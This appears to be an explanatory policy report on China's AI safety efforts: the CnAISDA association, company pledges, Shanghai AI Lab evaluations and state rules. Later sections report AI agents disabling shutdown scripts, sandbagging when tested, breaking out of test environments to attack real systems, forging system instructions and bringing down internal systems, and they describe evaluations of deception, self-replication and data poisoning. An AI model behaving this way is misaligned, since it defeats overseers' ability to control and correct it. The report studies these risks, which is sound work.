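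The four best-known figures have all warned of severe risk, in different ways. Yao, a computer scientist, told a Shanghai audience in 2024 that humanity could be "eliminated". In June 2025 he warned more specifically that models will deceive people once they are intelligent enough, according to *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), a memo from MIRI, an American research institute that campaigns on extinction risk. He also helped found the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of meetings at which Chinese and Western scientists draft joint warnings.

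Zeng has given the strongest warnings. He told the UN Security Council in 2023 that AI might cause human extinction in the short or long term. In April 2026, on a panel with US Senator Bernie Sanders, he said that nobody has "a practical way to keep superintelligence safe enough" to avoid catastrophic risk. Xue, a policy scholar, focuses more on institutions. He co-wrote a 2024 article in Science that warned of "an irreversible loss of human control", and he complained on the same panel that existing agreements on AI are fragmented and less effective than they should be.

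Fu approaches the subject as a diplomat. In a newspaper article published the day after the launch, she urged the leading AI powers to work together on catastrophic risks even while they compete. She also argued that open-source models are safer in one respect, because outsiders can find their flaws, but conceded that they may be easier to misuse. Here she disagreed with Yoshua Bengio, who fears that openly releasing ever more powerful models could end in catastrophe. Her position suits Chinese developers, who are among the world's leading producers of open models, but many researchers elsewhere also hold it. In July 2025 Fu, Yao and Xue signed a statement with Bengio that some AI systems already show a tendency to undermine their makers' attempts to control them.

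It is hard to dismiss all this as a performance for foreigners, because some of these people were giving such warnings years before CnAISDA existed, and Yao gave one of his starkest at a conference in China. But we can't infer from their sincerity what the state wants from them. MIRI, which wrongly dates the association's founding to June 2025, lists their warnings beside speeches by Xi Jinping and other leaders as evidence that China is willing to coordinate. A professor's fear of extinction is a different kind of evidence from a leader's call for global governance, and only the leader can commit the country to anything.

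### What it proposed in Paris

CnAISDA shared a document at the launch with six proposals for international cooperation. Singer and colleagues reproduce them in English and Chinese.

| Proposal | What CnAISDA wanted | "Catastrophic or existential" risk? |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Global governance | The UN as the central forum, with safety institutes sharing good practice; the means to curb "dangerous models" | Not in those words |
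| 2. Misuse | Joint action against disinformation and against the use of AI by terrorists, extremists and organised crime | No |
| 3. Substantial risks | Scientific agreement on risks and red lines, early warning thresholds, more spending on safety research | Yes |
| 4. Transparency and accountability | Shared information on standards, regulation and research | No |
| 5. Technical safeguards | Research networks, expert panels to identify and assess risks, exchange of tools | No |
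| 6. Capacity-building | Help for developing countries, including platforms for safety testing | No |

Only the third proposal explicitly addresses the worst outcomes. CnAISDA wanted the world to agree on thresholds that would give early warning of systems posing "catastrophic or existential risks". Nine months earlier, Chinese officials had attended the Seoul ministers' meeting but had not joined a plan to identify thresholds for severe risk. The proposal therefore gives some support to the view that Beijing objected in Seoul to the process rather than the idea, especially since CnAISDA put the UN at the centre of its proposal. This support is limited because the government backed the association's creation but may not have endorsed everything it wrote.

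The first proposal is more ambitious than it looks, because to curb the "proliferation and operation" of a dangerous model, somebody has to know that the model exists, judge it dangerous and be able to stop its developer. CnAISDA did not say who that should be. Curbing the open models Fu defended would also be very difficult, since people who have downloaded a model can keep running it whatever its maker decides.

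The two language versions differ slightly. The Chinese text asks for early warning of catastrophic systems but does not mention thresholds, which are more demanding because governments or scientists would have to agree on them in advance. It also includes testing among the tasks of the expert panels in the fifth proposal, which the English text does not. These differences may just be translators' choices. Both versions use the words "catastrophic" and "existential", so the alarming language was not reserved for English readers.

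The speeches that day were much milder, at least as the organisers summarised them in Tsinghua University's *“China AI Development and Safety Association” Successfully Hosted an Official Side Event* (2025). The stated theme was progress in AI technology and its application, and the main aims were to close the gap between rich and poor countries and spread the benefits of AI. Yao praised the low cost of DeepSeek's models and spoke of risks only in general terms. The head of an industry ministry laboratory described AI in farming, business and hospitals.

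The clearest warnings of extreme risk in this account came from foreign guests. Max Tegmark wanted powerful systems to meet strict safety standards before release, as new medicines must. Duncan Cass-Beggs, of a Canadian think tank, argued that preventing a loss of control depends mostly on the few countries with the most advanced technology, and that the UN's role in such problems is still limited. His argument is awkward for a plan that puts the UN at the centre, though he also called a global network of safety institutes essential.

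### Safety first, or development first?

The association's English name puts "safety" before "development". Its Chinese name, 中国人工智能发展与安全研究网络, reverses the order and means "China AI Development and Safety Research Network". Singer and colleagues suggest that the English order may be meant to stress safety to foreigners, while development remains the priority at home. The Chinese order would not seem odd to Chinese readers, since balancing development and *anquan* ("safety") is one of Xi's central themes, as DigiChina points out.

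The difference is easy to overstate. Tsinghua University's English account of the launch used "Development and Safety" in the headline and "Safety and Development" in the last paragraph. If the founders had meant the word order as a careful signal to foreigners, they would probably have kept it consistent in their own announcement. Fu's article calls the body a "Network", which is closer to the Chinese. Singer and colleagues think "Association" may have been chosen partly to avoid confusion with the institute network.

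### Beside the British institute

Singer and colleagues' findings from June 2025 show how far CnAISDA was from the British model.

| | British institute | CnAISDA |
|---|---|---|
| Legal status | Government body | Coalition of existing institutions; exact relationship with government unclear |
| Staff | More than 100, full-time | None found |
| Budget | £50 million a year | None found |
| Testing | Tests companies' models for dangerous abilities, such as biological and cyber ones | None of its own; some members test models |
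| Audience | The government and developers at home, and institutes abroad | Mainly foreign institutes and experts; website in English only |

That October, an article in AI Frontiers repeated the findings about staff, budget and website. The same three researchers wrote both pieces, so the article updates the earlier one but doesn't independently confirm it.

The comparison is a little unfair to CnAISDA, because its members have laboratories, staff and money, and together could probably do much of what a safety institute does. But each member remains independent, and there is no sign that anyone at CnAISDA can tell the Shanghai laboratory or CAICT which model to test, or make a Chinese company provide a model for testing.

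CnAISDA's coalition structure is less unusual than the comparison with Britain suggests. Canada, France and India have also spread the work of a safety institute across existing organisations. Canada and France both belong to the institute network, so a coalition can be a member. Singer and colleagues add that CnAISDA is closer than many of the newer institutes to the original concern with catastrophic risk. On paper, it shares its structure with France's institute and some of its subject matter with Britain's. These similarities don't make up for its lack of resources, because a network still needs somebody to organise its work.

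### What do the backers want from it?

In their Carnegie paper, Singer and colleagues distinguish the experts' sincere worry from the state's wish to take part in global discussions. They write that CnAISDA is "a passport to important conversations" for the party and a platform that makes the experts' concern respectable. Its design serves both, because it lets China discuss frontier risk abroad without placing binding safety requirements on its own developers.

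They also raise a more hopeful possibility, that the group is influencing China's leaders. Their main evidence is an April 2025 study session on AI held by the Politburo, the party's top 24 officials. The official summary warned of "unprecedented risks and challenges" and called for systems of "technical monitoring, risk warning, and emergency response". This sounds like what CnAISDA had proposed two months earlier.

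However, the evidence for a connection is weak. According to Concordia AI, the scientist who briefed the Politburo was Zheng Nanning, a former president of Xi'an Jiaotong University. The university is not a CnAISDA member, and Zheng is not among the association's prominent figures. China's ambassador to the UN had already called for "effective risk warning and response mechanisms" in July 2023, according to MIRI, so the vocabulary is older than CnAISDA. Yao and Xue may well have had some influence through their own contacts with the leadership, but they had those contacts before the association existed.

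DigiChina gave a simpler explanation a few days before the launch. China had been left out of the institute network, and CnAISDA was a way to get "a seat at the international AI safety table". The organisation's behaviour fits this very well. Its founders launched it at a summit abroad, gave it a website only foreigners were likely to read, and said its job was to represent China in talks with other institutes. DigiChina and Carnegie largely agree about what the state wants, but Carnegie's account also explains why these particular experts spent years pushing for such a body, and why they wrote about existential risk in a document that could have won them a seat without it.

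Geopolitechs came closest to the presence reading. It described CnAISDA as "not even a concrete organization", because the association had no secretariat or executive body, and called its significance "questionable" unless it acquired an agenda, authority and resources. Geopolitechs expected the association to represent China in talks with foreign institutes, but described it as unlikely to test models any time soon.

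The best reply is that a contact point can be useful even if it adds no new capacity. Singer and colleagues call this "a clear docking point for international coordination". Before 2025, a foreign institute that wanted to discuss a dangerous capability had to guess which of a dozen Chinese organisations had official approval. Now it can contact one organisation, whose people know both the science and the government. This could matter a good deal in an emergency, when there would be no time to work out whom to call.

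That is a good argument for having CnAISDA, but it doesn't show that CnAISDA works. A contact point needs someone whose job is to answer, which an organisation without staff may not have. It also needs foreign institutes that are willing to call, and Singer and colleagues expected CnAISDA to struggle to find partners for sensitive work such as joint testing. The lack of resources limits what conversations with CnAISDA can lead to, but it doesn't prove that China set the association up for show, since its main purpose was conversation, which requires few resources.

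### What it has done since

CnAISDA's first large public event after Paris was a three-hour plenary on development and safety at the World AI Conference (WAIC) in Shanghai in July 2025. It was the first of the conference's main sessions to be explicitly about safety. Yu Xiaohui, the head of CAICT, warned that people could misuse advanced AI to help make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Concordia AI thought the warning significant because CAICT advises the government and helps to write standards. Chinese companies' voluntary safety commitments were also updated at the conference under CnAISDA's name.

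Other sessions covered the risks of AI agents and technical verification, meaning ways to check whether developers or countries are keeping to an agreement. According to AI Frontiers, many in the audience were probably hearing these ideas for the first time. Introducing them is a real if modest achievement for an organisation that relies mostly on its members' time.

Singer and colleagues had proposed this conference as an early test, and the result was mixed. Premier Li Qiang said that humans should always control AI, but according to Concordia AI, the official summary of his speech was very similar to the previous year's. By October the three researchers had concluded that CnAISDA had "so far taken little substantive action" on risks that could affect the whole world.

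A year later, on 18 July 2026, the association held a closed evening meeting on frontier AI and critical infrastructure at the same conference, according to Tsinghua University's *Closed-Door Evening Dialogue on “Frontier AI Safety and Critical Infrastructure”* (2026). More than 70 people came, including members of conference delegations from Britain, the United States, the Netherlands, Singapore, South Korea and India, and science officials from foreign embassies. Yao named three main kinds of frontier risk: misuse, loss of control over long tasks, and "cognitive erosion", which presumably means that people's thinking gets weaker. He also presented his Tsinghua team's work on automated testing. Other speakers covered safety benchmarks and a scale for rating how mature an organisation's safety practices are.

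This programme was closer to a safety institute's work than the speeches in Paris had been. Participants discussed how to test frontier models and whether countries could recognise one another's standards, which might one day spare developers from repeating the same tests in each market. They also discussed the "positioning and role of AI safety research institutions", so the purpose of these institutions was apparently still unsettled.

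There is no public evidence that CnAISDA has gained the means to do more. A short news item from Tsinghua University lists the same eight members as at the launch and mentions no staff, budget, joint test or agreement with a foreign institute. The item might have left such things out, and the last direct finding that CnAISDA had no staff or budget dates from October 2025. But a signed partnership with, say, the British or Singaporean institute would have been worth announcing, and the organisers wrote only that CnAISDA "will further strengthen" its exchanges with institutes around the world. Foreign guests are willing to attend its meetings, but that takes much less commitment than working with it.

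CnAISDA's leading figures do much of their safety work outside the association. In April 2026 Yao met Bengio and other scientists in London for the fifth of the International Dialogues, organised by the Safe AI Forum and an Oxford institute. They warned that groups with limited technical skill could acquire some state-level cyberattack methods within a year, according to Tsinghua University's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026). In China, Zhou Bowen chairs a separate group that first met in March, and Wei Kai is one of his deputies. The newsletter AI Safety in China reports that the group's other leaders come from state cybersecurity bodies and a research institute of the public security ministry, none of which belongs to CnAISDA. If the association closed, most of this work would probably continue, but China would lose its designated partner for official institutes abroad.

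### Has a new organisation in Shanghai replaced it?

In July 2025 China proposed a world AI cooperation organisation headquartered in Shanghai. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks*, an article about a framework released that September, predicted that the new organisation was "set to replace" CnAISDA as China's main vehicle for AI safety governance. Under this forecast, Chinese regulators would keep writing the rules at home, while the new organisation would represent China and its allies abroad, including at the UN.

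The organisation, WAICO, was founded on 16 July 2026, when 29 countries signed its agreement. The replacement had not happened two days later, when CnAISDA held its evening meeting in the same city and the organisers still described CnAISDA as representing China in exchanges with foreign institutes. There is also reason to doubt that it will happen in the form Geopolitechs expected. WAICO belongs to 29 governments, so it can't easily act as China's side in a technical discussion with the British institute. Its purpose is also different. *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, 2026) describes it as a project to build infrastructure and skills, aimed at developing countries.

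The forecast looks better as a prediction about political attention. Xi himself gave the speech presenting WAICO, while CnAISDA, which had run a plenary the year before, held a closed evening meeting. The closed format may have suited the subject, since officials and researchers talk more freely about weaknesses in critical infrastructure without an audience. But KBC's *First global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026) reports that WAICO's founding agreement also makes "safe" AI one of its aims. If WAICO's members decide to run their own tests or write safety standards, CnAISDA could still have little left to represent. Graylin and colleagues were still waiting to see WAICO's first substantive programme of work.

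## Has safety work in China followed the signatures?

Chinese laboratories, companies and standards bodies have done a good deal of work on severe AI risk since the Bletchley summit, but nearly all of it is voluntary. Chinese law requires developers to show before release that their models give politically acceptable answers. As of September 2026, it did not require them to check whether a model could help someone build a biological weapon, though new rules on hacking and AI agents were forthcoming. Western analysts disagree, partly over terminology, about whether the voluntary work or the gaps in the law matter more.

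### What does *anquan* cover?

Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment thinks the official meaning of *anquan* (安全), the word for both safety and security, has widened to include international concerns, such as the fear that AI could threaten human existence. In *China’s Views on AI Safety Are Changing—Quickly* (2024), he argued that these concerns had become a higher priority for Beijing but remained tied to geopolitical competition. Jack Clark, a co-founder of the American AI company Anthropic, made a stronger claim in 2025: "China cares about the same safety risks as us."

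The Third Plenum's call for AI safety supervision gives this view some support. In an interview with the China Media Project, a research group that studies Chinese political language, one specialist pointed out that the call concerned public safety rather than content.

Alex Colville, then a researcher at the China Media Project, disagreed in July 2025. His main evidence was a set of standards that the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, released that March to take effect in November. The standards require developers to filter their training data and guard against 31 "main safety and security risks". Some of these risks match international standards, but the list begins with violations of "core socialist values", such as undermining national unity. Developers must also keep a bank of at least 2,000 test questions, in every language their service supports, and update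 it monthly.

Western laboratories also call this kind of testing red-teaming, but they usually test for different things. One of the bodies that drafted the standards helped write a set of sample questions that classify advocacy of human rights as a possible threat to state power, and some academic research and public art as possible extremism.

Colville also found that 10 of the 17 companies that signed a Chinese AI safety pledge in December 2024 had contributed to the standards. Drafting had begun by February 2024, so these 10 knew what the regulator meant by safety when they signed. Their contributions are weaker evidence of what the companies themselves meant, because a large Chinese developer could hardly refuse to help its regulator.

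Colville tested three Chinese chatbots: Zhipu AI's GLM-4.5, Alibaba's Qwen3 and DeepSeek's R1. He asked each in English to recommend Uyghur cultural preservation exchange programmes. Zhipu's and DeepSeek's models named none and replied that the government was working hard to preserve the culture of every ethnic group. Alibaba's model suggested some and also praised official efforts. When asked about the democratisation of Taiwan, Zhipu's model replied that no such process existed.

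Colville's test shows that political control affects the answers these models give foreigners in English. He reached DeepSeek's model through an outside provider, which suggests that the control is in the model itself and not just in a filter on the company's website. But he used only a few questions, and the models did not all behave alike. The answers also can't show whether the same companies test if their models could help with weapons or escape human control, since a developer can censor a model and also check it for dangerous abilities.

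Colville and Sheehan are largely describing different documents. The binding standards support Colville, while Sheehan's evidence comes from policy statements and research. *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk*, a post on LessWrong, a forum popular with AI safety researchers, points out that the binding standards are far more onerous than any Western rule on catastrophic risk. Chinese regulators evidently have the authority and staff to require tests before release, so if they haven't required tests for weapons risks, it is probably not because they are unable to.

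### What became of the companies' promises?

Zhipu AI, MiniMax and 01.AI, the three Chinese signatories of the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, each promised to publish a framework for managing severe risks.

Many more signed the December 2024 pledge. An industry alliance attached to CAICT, the state think tank, gathered 17 signatories, including Alibaba, Baidu, DeepSeek, Huawei and Tencent. According to AI Frontiers, the text closely mirrors the Seoul commitments. Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment saw in it "a surprising consensus" between leading developers in China and the United States. In July 2025 companies renewed the pledge under CnAISDA's name, with slightly more emphasis on frontier risks and international cooperation. DeepSeek, by then the Chinese developer best known abroad, did not sign the second version. Nobody has explained its absence, which may have been a change of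 mind or an oversight.

In October 2025, Elmgren, Singer and Guest reported in AI Frontiers that none of the Chinese signatories had fulfilled the Seoul commitments. This reflected badly on Zhipu, which had had 17 months to do so, but companies in other countries had also fallen behind, with "patchy" compliance.

Zhipu, now known as Z.AI, has since come closer. In November 2026 it published a risk framework with Concordia AI, the Beijing consultancy. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) covers open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. After releasing a model's weights, a company can no longer watch for abuse or cut off a dangerous user, as it could when the model ran only on its own servers.

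Tse and colleagues recommend doing more of the safety work before release and setting stricter limits. They say developers should deliberately train away a model's safeguards, to test it in the most dangerous form a skilled attacker could give it. Developers should also compare the result with what people can already do using other tools, because a model that adds nothing new adds little risk. The model is then placed in one of three zones: green for full release, yellow for restricted or gradual release, and red for models the developer should hold back. Tse and colleagues regard filtering hazardous material out of the training data as one of the most durable defences, since nobody can reactivate knowledge that the model never acquired.

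Zhipu, a Chinese signatory of the Seoul commitments, helped to write this serious document about severe risk. The document only partly fulfils those commitments, because it advises open-weight developers in general and does not commit Zhipu to holding back its next model. Tse and colleagues also left loss of control out of their list of risks because they saw no substantial evidence that open release makes it worse, although they adopt another Chinese framework's red lines on it.

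There is some evidence that Zhipu has acted on these ideas. According to Tse and colleagues, the company cited dual-use risks when it released its GLM-5.3 model in stages. Selected security partners examined the model first, wider access followed, and Zhipu published the full weights only after finishing its safety evaluations. This account comes from the company and its partner. Still, the delay is better evidence of safety work than a signature, because it put Zhipu at a disadvantage in a market where Chinese developers compete to release open models quickly.

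Other companies disclose less. Only five of China's ten leading AI firms reported the results of any safety evaluation between June 2025 and May 2026, according to a count by Concordia AI cited in NDTV's *As US Warns Of AI Risks, China Calls It 'Fear Marketing'*, which relays a New York Times report. Concordia also helped write Zhipu's framework, so much of the evidence on Chinese companies, favourable and unfavourable, comes from one organisation.

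Signing a pledge has not been a good predictor of openness. In October 2026 Colville, by then at the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, compared what Chinese laboratories had disclosed about AI agents that cheat on their tests (*If Chinese AI Goes Rogue, Expect Opacity*). DeepSeek, which had not signed the renewed pledge, was the most open. It admitted that its model had tried to forge official system instructions, found a way to the code-sharing site GitHub after losing its normal access, and brought down internal systems. MiniMax, which signed the Seoul commitments, was the least open. These examples cover only two companies and one kind of problem, and DeepSeek reportedly keeps the results of its own frontier risk tests private.

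The state also limits what companies can disclose. Zhipu kept a public list of software flaws that GLM-5.3 had found, but later took it down and said future findings would go through state databases. Under 2025 rules, companies must report serious cybersecurity incidents to the authorities but do not have to tell the public. Colville found no evidence that a Chinese model had broken out of a properly secured test environment, but he doubts outsiders would hear about it if one did.

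Disclosure outside China was still imperfect in 2026. OpenAI and Anthropic reported several incidents in which their agents had attacked outside systems, though no comprehensive federal law required them to. But in the best-known case, the public first learned of the attack from the victim, Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. More importantly, California, New York and the European Union have decided to require frontier developers to publish safety policies rather than rely on voluntary pledges alone, while China has made no equivalent change.

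### What did the Shanghai laboratory test?

The most detailed Chinese work on frontier risk comes from the Shanghai AI Laboratory, one of CnAISDA's members. In July 2025 the laboratory published a risk framework, written with Concordia AI, and a long report on the results of applying it to 18 models.

In *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*, Shanghai AI Lab (2025) judges each danger by where people use the model, who or what might cause harm with it, and which abilities would make the harm possible. A "red line" is an outcome the laboratory considers intolerable, and a "yellow line" is an early warning. If a model crosses a yellow line, its developer should strengthen safeguards and control who uses it. If it crosses a red line, the developer should suspend development or release.

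The tests covered seven areas. In one cybersecurity test, a model had to break into a server and find a hidden piece of text. Other tests checked whether it could spot errors in a biological laboratory procedure, shift someone's opinions in conversation, or deliberately do badly on an evaluation to hide its abilities. For self-replication, an agent had to copy its own weights and software to another machine and get the copy running without human help.

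A second edition, by Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*, appeared in February 2026.

| | July 2025 | February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Models tested | 18 | 13 |
| Chinese models | 8, from DeepSeek and Alibaba | 8, from Alibaba, ByteDance, MiniMax, Moonshot, Tencent and Zhipu AI |
| Foreign developers | Anthropic, Google, Meta, Mistral, OpenAI | Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, xAI |
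| Areas | Cyber offence; biological and chemical risks; persuasion; deception; uncontrolled AI research; self-replication; collusion between agents | Cyber offence; persuasion; deception; uncontrolled AI research; self-replication |

In 2025 no model crossed a red line, and none crossed the yellow line for cyber offence or uncontrolled AI research. Most were in the yellow zone for persuasion. Certain reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering, were in the yellow zone for deception or self-replication. Shanghai AI Lab could not rule out that most of the models belonged in the yellow zone for biological and chemical risks, and wanted more detailed study before making a stronger claim. Newer models also tended to score worse on safety in cyber offence, persuasion and collusion.

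Liu and colleagues made several of the tests harder. They expanded one set of simulated cyberattacks to 32 environments, and found that models solved easier hacking problems quickly but failed those that needed long planning. They also found that making just 1% to 5% of the training data bad could make a model dishonest in unrelated subjects. The new edition also covers remedies. One training method cut models' susceptibility to manipulation by up to 62%, but reminding an agent to be safe gave only superficial protection.

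The February edition has two important gaps. It has no new biological or chemical tests, although that was the area of greatest uncertainty the year before, and it lists no DeepSeek models. The hacking results are also out of date, because the laboratory stopped testing on 31 January 2026, before Anthropic revealed Mythos, the model whose hacking ability alarmed both the US and Chinese governments.

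These reports still count heavily against the idea that China has only attended meetings. Chinese researchers spent considerable time testing Chinese models for dangers unrelated to censorship. They tested models from Zhipu and MiniMax, two of the three Chinese signatories of the Seoul commitments, among others. Zeng Yi's institute in Beijing published its own frontier risk benchmark, *ForesightSafety Bench* (Tong, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), the same month. But the Shanghai laboratory tested models that companies had already released, and it has no known power to make developers act on the results. AI Frontiers judged in October 2025 that Chinese evaluation work remained far less mature than British and American work.

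### What does the state require?

Singer and colleagues thought the Politburo's April 2025 call for monitoring, risk warning and emergency response might lay a foundation for regulation. The fullest official elaboration since then is in the AI Safety Governance Framework from TC260, the national cybersecurity standards committee.

The committee has published a new version every September since 2024. Geopolitechs calls version 1.0 a "declaration" that set out principles and three classes of risk: flaws in AI itself, dangers in its use, and wider effects on society. It already covered access to knowledge about nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, and the risk of AI escaping human control. Version 2.0 was more of an "instruction manual". It listed over 30 measures for different stages of a model's life, and its proposed safeguards included shut-off switches. The Carnegie Endowment (2025)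 singled out its call for a national system of AI safety assessment.

The CAC guided the drafting of TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026), and state research bodies and companies took part, according to Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026). Its preface says that AI has begun to show signs of improving itself at an accelerating rate, and urges vigilance about whether AI's speed and direction will exceed human foresight and control. The framework also calls for research into shared rules for catastrophic risks, and repeats the Politburo's list almost word for word.

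They also describe specific ways control might fail, all of which a Western specialist would recognise. One passage describes models that disabled a shutdown script to keep working, or performed badly on purpose once they recognised a test. Others broke out of a test environment and attacked real systems to improve their scores, which presumably refers to OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face.

Two other passages in TC260's safety document show different priorities. TC260 makes promoting AI innovation the "first" task, and its list of supply chain risks includes countries that use export controls to cut off chips and software. The second passage is a complaint about American trade policy, like the one in Wu Zhaohui's speech at Bletchley.

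None of the three versions is law. The table sorts the main Chinese measures by whether developers have to obey them.

| Measure | Date | Main subject | Does it bind developers? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generative AI regulation | 2023 | Political content; registration before release | Yes |
| CAC generative AI standards | In effect November 2025 | 31 risks, political ones first | In practice, because registration depends on meeting them |
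| Incident reporting rules | 2025 | Serious cybersecurity incidents | Yes, but reports go only to the authorities |
| Policy on AI agents | May 2026 | Includes "operational loss of control" | Partly; its legal force is unclear |
| AI Safety Governance Framework | 2024, 2025, 2026 | Wide, including weapons and loss of control | No |
| AI agent safety standard | In drafting, 2026 | Safety of AI agents | It would, once issued |
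| Cybercrime law | In draft, 2026 | Includes use of models to write malicious code | It would, once passed |

The last few rows show the most important change since 2025. The CAC, the economic planning commission and the industry ministry jointly issued the May policy. According to *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control*, a Reuters report reprinted in The Standard, developers must get better at detecting, blocking and recovering from improper behaviour by agents. Brian Tse of Concordia AI expects the agent safety standard to be the first mandatory one in the world. The standard will bring frontier safety into binding Chinese rules for the first time if it deals with agents that evade human control, but it will change much less if it is mostly about data leaks and faulty permissions.

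Models need official approval before release in China, but NDTV reports that the law still does not require developers to test whether their models could help someone make chemical or biological weapons. Chinese scientists and officials have discussed this danger since at least 2024, and the Shanghai laboratory has tests for it.

Samm Sacks, a fellow at the American think tank New America, warns in *ما لم يفهمه الغرب عن سلامة الذكاء الاصطناعي في الصين*, an Arabic-language op-ed from November 2026, against concluding that Beijing only wants to protect the party. She accepts that control of information is central to Chinese regulation. But she describes a CAC-linked report on frontier risks, published in September, that a reader could mistake for an American or European one. It covers attacks on power and health systems and catastrophic loss of control over superintelligent AI. It also recommends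 evaluations before release but, like the framework, doesn't require anyone to carry them out.

### Do the people worried about frontier risk have any power?

Channing Lee of the Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP), an American think tank concerned with technological rivalry, thinks little safety work in China has followed the signatures. In SCSP's *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?* (2026), she argues that Americans weigh speed against safety, while Chinese officials weigh it against control, by which she means the party's command of information, data and social order.

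Lee matches the two sides to ministries, while admitting that the fit is imperfect. The Ministry of State Security, which runs China's civilian intelligence service, and the CAC represent control. The planning commission and the industry ministry represent speed, and are carrying out a plan for more than 70% of the economy's relevant users to adopt AI agents and smart devices by 2027, and more than 90% by 2030. A smaller group, including the Shanghai laboratory, some academics and parts of the science ministry, cares about frontier risk but appears to have "far less institutional authority" than the others.

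Her best evidence is an essay that Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, published in September 2026. Chen lists six kinds of AI risk. The first is political security, in particular the risk that hostile forces might use fake videos and automated accounts to spread rumours and cause unrest. He recommends stronger party leadership, tighter control of data and more domestic technology, and does not suggest slowing down. A Bloomberg report in The Business Times, *China spy chief warns of AI risks as Anthropic CEO urges brakes*, similarly finds that he sees the dangers mainly in terms of political control, foreign threats and strategic rivalry.

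Lee's argument also explains how companies behave. A Chinese developer may lose its permission to operate if its model gives a politically unacceptable answer about Taiwan, but no law requires it to test for biological risk. SCSP accepts that the companies' safety work is real, but political and commercial survival come first.

According to *AI Safety in China #24*, an issue of Concordia AI's newsletter, a major state-affiliated think tank acknowledged that humans might lose control of very advanced AI but ranked this as a medium-to-low priority because it seemed unlikely in the near term. Chan (2026) offers a reason in the New York Times essay *China is scared of AI*. Chinese companies have less computing power than their American rivals, so they expect AI that rapidly improves itself to be a long way off, and policymakers seem to agree. Officials who believe this can be sincere about safety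 and still see no urgent need for rules.

Lee concedes that the division between ministries is less tidy than her outline. She places the CAC in the control camp, yet it oversees the committee that wrote about models deceiving their testers. Both of her "speed" ministries signed the policy on agents escaping control. In September Wang Lihong, a senior CAC official, called for particular vigilance about frontier models that break out of test environments and attack real systems. Some of the scientists' concerns have therefore reached powerful officials, even though the scientists themselves may have little authority.

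The AI safety concerns that have advanced furthest in China are those its security ministries had reason to share. An agent that hacks a power grid is both a frontier AI risk and an ordinary national security problem. Chen's essay named Anthropic's Mythos and an OpenAI cyber model as potential dangers to Chinese infrastructure, The Standard reports. No comparably powerful body seems to have taken up the risk of AI-aided biological weapons, which may be why that risk has led to tests and guidance but no legal duty.

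Some of the scientists are still trying to persuade the party directly. On 30 September 2026 Zeng Yi wrote in Study Times, a newspaper for party officials, that nobody should develop or deploy superintelligent AI until people can be sure of controlling it. He warned of a disaster comparable to Chernobyl. Colville, whose earlier article had questioned whether Chinese and Western ideas were converging, thought the party hierarchy might now be taking catastrophic risk more seriously. But Zeng's advice conflicts with the plans of at least one leading company, Zhipu. Its goals, Tang Jie of Zhipu has said, are superintelligence and AI that improves itself.

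### How much of this came from the summits?

The company pledges have the clearest link to the summits. The December 2024 text closely follows the Seoul commitments, which were first made in May 2024. Chinese companies might have promised something anyway, but they were unlikely to have used the same terms. China's government signed nothing at Seoul, so this influence can't have depended on an official signature.

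Bletchley's clearest contribution was the International AI Safety Report, which China had agreed to support. Tse and colleagues rely on the report's 2026 edition throughout their framework, including when they discuss the benefits and dangers of open release. The 2023 commitment therefore indirectly influenced what a Chinese company published on severe risk three years later.

The Shanghai laboratory's testers used the British institute's Inspect software, but they also cite the risk policies and evaluations of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, and of METR, an American organisation that tests AI models. Chinese researchers could have read all of this, and downloaded Inspect, even if their government had never attended a summit. But they might have lacked the political cover that Singer and colleagues think the summits provided. This is hard to test, because nobody can observe what Chinese researchers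 would have dared to publish without that cover.

The summits had much less influence on China's binding rules. The generative AI regulation was in force before Bletchley, and the CAC's 2025 standards extend its focus on content. Xinhua presents the AI Safety Governance Framework as an implementation of Xi's Global AI Governance Initiative, which also predates Bletchley. That is limited evidence, since Beijing would be unlikely to credit a British summit. Version 3.0 of the framework offers a further clue, since it recommends WAICO, the organisation China hosts, for international cooperation.

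Incidents and new capabilities, which would have alarmed any security ministry, explain the recent rules better than the signatures do. In *AI ‘warning shots’ focus Beijing on national security risks*, an AFP report in Hürriyet Daily News, Tse says that jumps in capability, widely reported incidents and the automation of AI development had all made the subject a higher priority for Beijing. Programmers in California had also just claimed that they had used AI to build a program able to compromise millions of accounts on WeChat, China's dominant messaging app.

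Domestic pressures have a similar effect. Sacks observes that Chinese rules often follow incidents at home, when the party needs to show that it is listening. Protests by taxi drivers in Wuhan against Baidu's driverless cars, for example, caught the leadership's attention. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) describes Chinese AI policy as moving in cycles and attributes the latest cycle to DeepSeek's breakthrough, which sped up the adoption of AI.

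Direct diplomacy is another possible influence. Julian Gewirtz, who worked on China policy in the Biden White House, recalls in ChinaTalk's *Xi-Trump to talk AI Safety, Huh?* that Beijing at first gave American requests to discuss AI safety a "cold shoulder". He says it became willing to talk after seeing that other countries expected the two powers to show leadership and that talking had little downside. Those reasons help explain why China joined the discussions, but they explain very little about why it would regulate its own developers.

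A large accident could change Chinese policy faster than any of these. Kendra Schaefer, head of technology research at the consultancy Trivium, believes that China takes AI risk seriously but rejects the idea that its own progress is the problem. In Trivium China Podcast's *China Isn't Ignoring AI risk. It's rejecting America's Version of It*, she discusses a major security incident as the one thing that might make Beijing reconsider the open release of powerful models. She expects Beijing would then close itself off and keep the incident secret, based on its conduct during the Covid-19 pandemic.

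## Is China moving from the summits to forums of its own?

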